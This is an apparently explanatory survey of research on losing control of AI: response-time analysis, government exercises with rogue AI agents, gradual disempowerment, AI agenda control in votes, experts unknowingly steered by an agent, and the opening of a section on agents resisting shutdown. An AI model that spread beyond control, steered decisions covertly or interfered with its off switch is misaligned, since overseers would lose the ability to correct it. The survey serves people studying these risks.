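People can also react to a small failure by choosing a disastrous new goal. Chin and colleagues imagine a case in which the reaction causes nearly all the harm. A government's AI system for watching a border makes too many errors, so the government sends troops to fill the gap while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country takes this for aggression, and a war begins that neither side wanted.

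### Sensing, deciding and intervening

A control loop can break at any stage. Some pollsters have used AI models to simulate public opinion instead of asking people, and their results have reportedly become less accurate. A party that relied on such polls would campaign in the wrong places, even though no AI system had taken over any of its decisions.

A decision-maker with good sensors can still fail if its model of the situation is poor. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting and killing her, but it failed to classify her correctly as a pedestrian or predict her path. A correct decision can also fail if it is carried out too late, as when a doctor prescribes the right antibiotic but the infection spreads before the pharmacy supplies it.

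Chin and colleagues think AI makes people more likely to respond too late, partly because once some people use algorithms to produce documents and decisions faster, everyone else needs algorithms to keep up. Speed also helps attackers. In one espionage campaign, hackers used Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, to carry out much of the operation faster than any human team could. People had set the agent's goals, but the defenders still had to respond to an attack moving at machine speed.

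### Having enough responses

In 1956 the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Responses also have to come often enough and reach far enough, as well as be strong enough. In 2014 the Swiss air force operated only during business hours, so Switzerland had to call on France and Italy when an incident occurred outside those hours.

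Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could warm a room in a blizzard won't do so if someone has set it never to run at full power. Similarly, a ministry that has the legal power to close a data centre but no procedure for using that power may be unable to act in an emergency.

AI can leave people with fewer ways to respond. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it cut its workforce. It later admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. People can also lose skills. In one set of experiments, some participants worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. Those participants then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. An organisation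 that plans to return to manual work in an emergency should therefore check from time to time that its staff can still do the work.

AI can also add disturbances. An office that can answer any single request for information may be unable to answer a thousand at once. The courts and journals swamped with AI-generated fakes have this problem, because checking a fake still takes more work than producing one. Chin and colleagues see the extreme scenario, in which AI overwhelms every human institution, as a case of the same problem.

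Having several suppliers protects a business less if they all fail together. Three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of large language models through programming interfaces in 2025, so a fault at one of them could disrupt many businesses on the same day, including those that would normally cover for each other.

### Parts that work against each other

Two booksellers on Amazon once used software that set each one's price based on the other's. The programs drove the price of a single book above $23 million, too high for anyone to buy it. Each seller's rule was reasonable, but together the rules worked against Amazon's goal of making sales. This was a failure of the fourth requirement, aligned sub-goals, and it happened without any program seizing control.

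More often, an AI system works towards something close to what its owner wanted. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that company policy ruled out, presumably because its makers had built it to be helpful. In the Netherlands, officials used AI to pick out welfare applicants for fraud checks and wrongly accused thousands of families.

The obvious remedy, binding the parts more tightly to the goals of the whole, makes them less able to adapt. A delivery company that dictates every turn to its drivers keeps them on the planned route, but leaves them stuck when a road closes. Similarly, an AI agent with narrow instructions is easier to supervise but less useful in situations nobody foresaw, so organisations that face many surprises will be tempted to loosen the instructions.

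### The time available

A control loop that works may still be too slow. Let *T* be the time from the start of a harmful process until the harm becomes irreversible. People can prevent irreversible harm only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(intervene) < *T*

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success, because a timely response can still be wrong or too weak. The formula also assumes that the stages happen in order, but people sometimes act before they understand the problem, for instance by shutting everything down as a precaution.

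Suppose a water company lets an AI system operate the gates of its reservoirs. The system misjudges the coming rain and starts releasing water that the region needs for the dry season. It isn't resisting anyone, but the company's response can take 96 hours: up to 24 to detect the problem, because the company checks water levels once a day, 36 for engineers to rule out a leak and a broken gauge, 12 for managers to agree to override the system, and 24 for crews to drive from gate to gate and close them by hand. The mistake becomes irreversible after 60 hours because the AI system opens many gates at once. It would have taken 240 hours when human operators opened one gate at a time.

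| Hours (all invented) | Human operators | AI system | AI system, plus automatic alarms and diagnosis | Faster AI system, plus alarms, diagnosis and advance permission to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 24 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 36 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Decide | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Intervene | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total response** | **96** | **96** | **43** | **31** |
| **Time until irreversible** | **240** | **60** | **60** | **30** |
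| Result | 144 hours to spare | 36 hours too late | 17 hours to spare | 1 hour too late |

When the AI system arrives, understanding becomes the bottleneck because it takes more than half of the 60 hours. The company can shorten that stage with better software, including AI. But then the system gets faster, leaving only 30 hours, and the crews' drive takes 24 of them. Faster AI tends to shift the bottleneck to whichever stage still runs at human or physical speed. In a government, that stage may well be deciding, because legal advice and negotiations with other countries are hard to speed up.

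The company can also allow more time to respond by limiting how many gates the system may open in a day, but this would give up some of the speed that made the system attractive. Giving up speed is easy for a water company with no competitors and harder for a trading firm.

The numbers above are made up, but the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides some real response times. For passive loss of control, the difficulty is more often that nobody knows *T*. For example, no instrument shows when the last employee who could do a job without AI retires.

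### Looking for late and missing actions

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such weaknesses before an accident. STPA examines how people and machines control one another throughout an organisation. Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that might break, which works well for machines that behave predictably and don't learn. Barrett and colleagues chose STPA for AI because it can also find dangers that don't come from a faulty part.

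The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning system states that could lead to those losses. They then draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Next, they ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when they shouldn't, give it too early or too late, end it too soon, or let it run too long. Finally, they look for circumstances that would cause these problems.

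In the invented water company, an action would be missing if nobody ordered the gates shut over a weekend. An action would be wrong if an engineer ordered another gate opened because a faulty gauge showed a full reservoir. The managers' override comes too late, and a crew that goes home after closing half the gates has stopped too soon. The next step in STPA is to look for the causes, which may be far from the software. For example, a manager may have cut the night shift, or a regulator may never have asked for a drill.

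AI can appear at two places in the diagram, as a controller and as something people control. The reservoir system controls the gates, and the engineers are meant to control the reservoir system. If an update has made the system less cautious and the engineers don't realize it, they may give it orders that would have been sensible for the old version. An analyst who only tested whether the software opened and closed the gates correctly would miss this problem.

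Barrett and colleagues study a simple arrangement during normal operation, and their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They acknowledge that they do not yet fully cover groups of interacting AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller. These omissions are important here because a market full of trading algorithms has no single controller. They also say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

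### Grading the damage

How much a late response matters depends on the severity and persistence of the harm that follows. Stix and colleagues use these two dimensions to grade events as deviation, bounded loss of control or strict loss of control. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and stopping what it has already set in motion. At the water company, switching off the software would stop it from doing more, but the water would keep flowing until someone closed the gates.

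The researchers reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies to see where discussions of loss of control fall on this scale. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction and count as strict loss. The other eight count as bounded loss: two disruptions of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. None of the 12 is mild enough to be a deviation, so Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" normally refers to something worse than anything AI has done so far.

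The scenarios are sorted by result because most involve several causes that set each other off and could not be separated consistently. This suits emergency planners, since a hospital needs the same number of beds in a pandemic however it began. It is less useful for prevention, because two scenarios can have the same grade even if people failed to notice the problem in one and noticed it but could not agree on a response in the other.

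The main weakness is that economic cost stands in for both dimensions. Stix and colleagues had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate on both axes, and their two-dimensional graph contains only one measurement. The scale is also logarithmic. A cost of $1.4 billion, the upper limit for a deviation, scores 62 out of 100, and $550 trillion scores 100, so the remaining 38 points cover a factor of nearly 400,000.

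The economic cost of an event is not a reliable sign of how long its effects last. A collapse of the payment system might be enormously expensive even if it lasted only a day. Citizens might permanently lose any say in how AI systems spend public money, with almost no measured cost if the economy kept growing. Bales's disenfranchisement might cost nothing. Stix and colleagues accept that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. They also note that extinction may be over-represented among their 12 scenarios because it is unusually easy to price. The grades seem to be a reasonable guide to sudden disasters but a poor guide to a gradual loss of influence.

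### How well could governments respond?

Nobody has yet faced a severe loss of control, so the evidence on how well people could respond comes from exercises and reviews of existing plans. In their RAND report on emergency preparedness, Somani and colleagues found gaps at most stages of the response. Governments and developers do not agree on which warning signs to look for. Detection depends heavily on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little checking by outsiders, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials would have to set one during the emergency. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may be too weak to contain an AI system, especially if it gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. RAND recommends regular drills, mandatory incident reporting,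 protection for whistleblowers and containment measures that developers can use quickly.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 for earlier detection. It adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research. At level 3, they form a consistent pattern across several incidents in real use. At level 5, the means of control have failed and corrections no longer work. Such a scale could also speed up decisions if governments agree beforehand what to do at each level. They may not be ready for that, since the institute ran two tabletop exercises and found that policymakers knew little about what loss of control might involve.

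*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND ran to try out the whole response to a loss of control over AI. In each, 11 to 14 current and former US officials and research analysts played senior members of the National Security Council. At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread through computer systems around the world.

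The players had most trouble understanding who had launched the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, but if it was an AI system, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

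Intervention was not much easier. The players rated the government's ability to shut down particular systems as poor. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, private companies owned many of them, and some of the equipment came from abroad. In one exercise they realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to coordinate a response. They wanted a detailed plan for finding infected systems and turning them off, and said that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out.

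The exercises don't show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumes that the rogue agents exist. The players also couldn't find out whether their measures would have worked. But the lack of a plan is real, and it is fairly easy to fix. Some governments have started to do so. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) judged that the federal AI Action Plan still left gaps in the government's ability to detect and contain serious incidents.

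If targeted measures failed, a government might consider extreme ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a single country could in principle carry out quickly: setting off an electromagnetic pulse high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and deploying specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025) reports that Vermeer found none of these reliable and warned of catastrophic side effects. The pulse and the internet shutdown would also disable much of what people need to organise a recovery. As societies depend more on computers, both become harder to use even as a last resort.

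### Would ordinary safeguards be enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people have much more time than these scenarios suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new AI method affects the world only after companies build products with it and people reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

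They also reject the idea that people must either align a superintelligence perfectly or lose control of it. Engineers already control powerful systems with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs. An AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so a dangerous tendency to misread instructions would probably show up early. Careful companies don't always lose to their competitors, either. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after its fatal crash, while the more careful Waymo expanded.

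Since no safeguard is perfect, Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that resilience is part of what makes a national AI strategy competitive. Resilience lengthens *T* in the timing condition, because a society with working backups can withstand a failure for longer before the harm becomes permanent.

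One reply is that software can spread faster than electric motors did, because a company doesn't have to rebuild a factory to give an AI agent access to its files. Klarna quickly handed most of its customer chats to AI, and Amazon's coding agent had enough access to cause a long outage. Both cases partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since Klarna hired people again and the outage ended within a day. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in early 2025, and by February 2026 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues were describing agents that could finish tasks that take people days or even weeks. As such agents become able to do more, companies have a stronger reason to accept the remaining risk.

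Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if triggered by misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. They consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. Their argument is theoretical and gives no probabilities, and the claim is easier to defend because it sets no time limit. A constant risk of 1% a year would give about a 63% chance of at least one event in a century. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that and still expect people to contain the event.

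The two sides agree on a good deal in practice. Stix and colleagues also recommend least privilege, along with careful limits on where organisations use AI and what tools they give it. Another advantage of resilience is that it works whoever is behind an attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence from doing harm would also protect against people who misuse an obedient one, and would make even freely available models much less dangerous. The post expresses less confidence that anyone can build such defences.

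The more troubling objection is to the safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most, that AI must earn trust before it gets important work. A long record of success shows a system is reliable under the conditions it has worked under so far, but it also gives people a good reason to stop checking its work, reassign the staff who used to do it and let their own skills lapse. By the time something unusual happens, the system may have more responsibility than ever, and the people who would have to step in may be badly out of practice.

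## Models and measurements of decisions handed over to AI

A whole society could fall out of practice in this way without any accident to warn people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if AI improves slowly, no AI system seeks power and each system does its assigned job.

### Institutions that need people

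People deliberately steer their societies when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But companies, governments and cultures also need human work and thought to keep going, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody demands it. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that it protects people more than their deliberate efforts do.

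People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and they can afford it because someone pays for their work too. If AI does most work more cheaply, wages disappear, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people moved to more complicated ones, but AI may be able to do those as well.

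Employers would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, because a company can copy an AI system in minutes and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. If students avoid a profession because they think AI will soon take it over, there will also be fewer people to do the work, and employers will need AI sooner.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but make a shrinking proportion of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages may not give much warning, since in a simplified model in the paper they rise while automation spreads and then collapse before automation is complete.

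The argument about culture starts from the fact that ideas have always needed people to spread them. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the people who use it, while an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and consume content could keep an idea going even if it helps no one. The paper's early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, though, and people produced most of its publicity. The argument about culture seems the most speculative part of the paper's case.

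The argument about the state has more historical precedent. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices, which helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Governments funded by oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, while automated forces might not. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders "wear the state like an exoskeleton" and avoid human checks. In that case the AI's obedience is part of the problem, though whether giving everyone obedient AI would help is a separate question.

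Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample. In many democracies they have a lot of political influence, although they no longer work or serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves. Still, both cases suggest that rights can outlast the dependence that helped create them, at least for some time.

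In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, governments will always need some officials who could refuse an order. But a government that needs a tenth as many officials can select them much more carefully for obedience, so the protection that possible refusal provides could weaken a great deal without disappearing.

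### Why one institution may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues think that using the state to protect people's place in the economy could move the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer go hungry, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what they read.

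Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson expects AI to raise productivity but fears that it could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations.

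Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their argument is most convincing as an account of incentives, and they give no probabilities. It depends on AI replacing people in almost all important roles, and on people failing to secure their position, for instance through shared ownership or constitutional rights, while they still can.

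### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

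For example, fake videos might destroy trust in the news, repeated cyberattacks might weaken the banks, and automation might leave many households without savings. A long power cut that a healthy society would survive could then lead to collapse, but the earlier damage would be most of the cause. Kasirzadeh therefore objects to the usual practice of treating misinformation, surveillance and job losses as "social" risks that have little to do with existential ones.

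Gradual disempowerment also proceeds by small steps, but it doesn't need a trigger or a collapse. Public services could run normally and GDP could grow every year while it happens. This makes it harder to detect than either of Kasirzadeh's scenarios, so some researchers have tried to measure directly the share of decisions that people make.

### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. Their model, published by RAND, is built on decisive coalitions. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced this idea, and *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) gives the formal definition. A set of members *C* is decisive if, for any two options *x* and *y*,

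if every member of *C* prefers *y* to *x*, then the group prefers *y* to *x*,

whatever the other members want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive on losing any one of its members. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They describe three mechanisms by which AI could change these figures:

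- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in the decision.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power and so become part of the decisive groups.
- **AI agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

RAND's "disenfranchisement" is narrower than Bales's, since people can lose their seats on one committee without humanity losing its influence over civilisation. If two of the five committee members retire and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. Every decisive coalition still consists entirely of people, but the smallest now has two members instead of three.

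Now suppose all five people stay and AI members join them, each with one vote. A motion needs more than half of all the votes.

| Members (invented example) | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 people, 4 AI | 5 | 126 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 people, 5 AI | 6 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 people, 6 AI | 6 | 462 | 0 | 1 |

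With four AI members, the people can still decide alone, but only if they are unanimous. With five, the people need at least one AI vote even when they all agree. With six, the AI members can decide alone if they are unanimous, and the people never can. Yet people still have most of the seats in the second row, and nobody has lost a vote in any row.

People make up 56% of the average minimal coalition when there are four AI members and 45% when there are six. Someone who tracked only this average would see a modest decline and miss the point at which people lost the ability to decide by themselves.

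Counting coalitions also doesn't measure how often each one forms. Four AI members might vote independently, or they might be copies of one model that nearly always agree. If they vote as a bloc, they need only one person on their side to win. If each of the five people is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, all five will oppose the bloc only once in 32 votes on average. The AI members will therefore get their way about 97% of the time, even though the people still have the formal power to outvote them.

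Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters, such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the committee with four AI members, a rule that every winning majority must include at least three people would rule out 45 of the 126 minimal coalitions, and the AI members could no longer win with the support of only one person.

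### Choosing the options

An AI system can control the agenda even if only people vote, most simply by leaving options out. If it cuts 40 proposals for a piece of land to two, the council may vote freely between them and never hear of the one that every member would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people don't know about the options they have lost.

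An AI system can also change the result without leaving anything out. Suppose five council members must choose between a library, a swimming pool and a park. Two prefer the library, then the pool, then the park. Two prefer the pool, then the park, then the library. The last prefers the park, then the library, then the pool. A majority therefore prefers the library to the pool, the pool to the park, and the park to the library. The council votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. Scheduling software decides the order, so it determines which option wins.

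| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Park against pool: pool wins 4–1 | Pool against library: library wins 3–2 | Library |
| Library against park: park wins 3–2 | Park against pool: pool wins 4–1 | Pool |
| Library against pool: library wins 3–2 | Library against park: park wins 3–2 | Park |

Every vote is human, honest and correctly counted, but the software determines the town's decision by setting the order of the votes. The members could respond by voting tactically in the first round. In this example, software designed to account for tactical voting could still produce any of the three results by using a different order.

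The order matters only because the majority's preferences form a cycle. If one option beat both of the others, it would win in any order, and the software could stop it only by leaving it out. Whether the software orders the options or leaves one out, any three people can still win any vote they are offered. An auditor who only counted decisive coalitions in the council chamber would therefore find no change, and would also have to examine how options reach the vote to detect agenda control.

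### When the loss becomes irreversible

The model has what Moon and Boudreaux call a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Everyone outside the coalition has lost all influence, and everyone inside it has a veto. If the coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator. Under majority voting, by contrast, many different coalitions can win, so a member who loses one vote may win a later one with other allies.

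Having only one minimal decisive coalition doesn't by itself show that people have lost control. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one, the entire jury. The terminal state is a danger to people only if they are not in the coalition, or if its AI members can veto everything people want. Any warning therefore has to include who is in the coalition.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to return from such a state. AI systems would be in control and would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And removing AI systems from all the institutions that relied on them would be expensive and complicated.

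In the committee example, the first reason applies once six AI members have joined, because the five people cannot then expel them without an AI vote. But a real committee usually answers to a body that could dissolve it, perhaps a board or a parliament. Voting could make the loss of control permanent only if AI members gained the same position in the bodies that make the rules.

The economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) supports the point about skills. It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular situation. People add to the shared knowledge when they make the effort to learn. If an AI agent gives them accurate advice about their own situation, they have less reason to make that effort, and the shared knowledge shrinks. According to the MIT Stone Center's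 summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, but very accurate AI can push shared knowledge below a critical threshold. In this model the damage comes from AI that works well, so making it more reliable wouldn't help. The result depends on people learning mainly because they need to, and it would weaken if schools or professional rules kept them learning anyway.

Removing AI from decisions is much harder in some cases than in others. Klarna went back to hiring people fairly quickly, but it was only one company, and trained staff were still available. If a whole industry had stopped training them ten years earlier, there would be nobody to hire. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making rather than assume they could.

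The RAND model fits committees, courts and parliaments better than it fits markets, where prices like that of the $23 million book aren't set by vote. The model also requires someone to decide who counts as a member. An AI delegate that votes exactly as its owner asks is arguably another way for the owner to vote. A minister who signs whatever the software drafts counts as a human member but contributes nothing. To classify such cases, researchers need to know what people do when they work with AI.

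### How much work has moved to AI?

According to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder of Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic put into use before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. By mid-2026, Claude wrote more than 80%, and engineers shipped about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. A later securities filing put the share for September above 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

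These figures measure who writes the code. Engineers can still decide what the code should do when AI writes it, but somebody has to check the result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human review has become the bottleneck. To read eight times as much code as carefully as before, engineers would need about eight times as long. If they don't have that time, they must slow the work down, read less closely or let AI do some of the checking.

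Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and grouped them into categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. "Led" is the level below full autonomy, at which AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. No category had reached full autonomy, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

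A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, even if the exact figures are uncertain because Claude rated its own contribution. But the figures don't show who chose the research questions. The same report's figures on supervision may be more informative. In August, Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of those went to a human reviewer. Perhaps very few of the records needed a person's attention, but here too people rely on AI to decide which ones they see.

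### Using AI and giving up a decision

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of AI advisors, asks participants separately whether they would consult an advisor, let it draft a message for them to review, or let it act on their behalf. Each role gives the AI more control than the last, but someone who always takes the advice has handed over as much as someone who lets the AI act. A better test of who decides is whether the result would have been different if the person had wanted something different.

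Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

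Each instruction from an expert in the task led Claude to take about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions were about twice as likely to end in success that the researchers could verify. Experts seem to delegate more because they can say exactly what they want and recognise a bad result. This is good evidence that people can use AI heavily and still direct it. However, the study left out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of the total and probably where people decide least.

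Counting a decision as the user's because the user announced it is also unreliable, since the user may have been repeating what Claude had just recommended.

### Experts who followed a coin toss

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), tested this with a randomised trial at Anthropic. They asked 50 professionals in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end an advice programme for farms. The analysts worked with Claude Code and had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), it was also instructed to change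 its position if the data were clearly against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Afterwards, more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

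The coin toss also set which final recommendation the agent favoured. Its direct effect on the recommendation was about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers treat this second result as exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can influence a conclusion mainly through the steps that lead to it, and that a manager who reviewed only the conclusion would be unlikely to notice.

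Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were reasonable, and trusting it may even have been sensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The analysts who used AI did better work while making fewer of the decisions themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that combination to drive people to hand over more.

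The trial has some weaknesses. The task was fictional and lasted about an hour, so the analysts had less reason to resist than they would with their reputations at stake. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which an ordinary assistant may do less forcefully. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the main effect is so large that these weaknesses seem unlikely to account for it. The analysts were also experts, and neither experience nor scepticism about AI reliably protected them.

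The effect could be larger across many organisations. If 20 teams use the same model and it has a preference, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for each option, or ask what the user thinks before giving an opinion. Boudreaux already writes down his own ideas before he consults a model.

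People who hand over a decision completely may also fail to notice that they did badly out of it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed staff volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated for them. Some agents ran on Opus and others on Haiku, a less capable model. The Decoder reports that people with Haiku agents got clearly worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus agents. Of 28 people who had both kinds of agent in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with Haiku. The experiment was small and had low stakes, but it suggests that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to find out whether delegation is serving people.

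RAND recommends watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If doctors reject 2% of an AI system's suggestions, the system may be right 98% of the time, or the doctors may have stopped reading them. An organisation could tell these apart by occasionally inserting suggestions it knows are wrong, at a point where someone can still catch them before they do harm. If the doctors accept most of those too, they are no longer making the decisions, even though they still sign the forms.

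## Corrigibility in theory and in developers' rules

Checking an AI system's decisions helps only if people can then change them. With most software, they can do this easily. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that cannot interfere with its own off switch. An agent that can send emails, run code and copy itself to other computers might be able to interfere, so whether it stops may depend on its goals as well as on what people want.

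### Why an agent might resist correction

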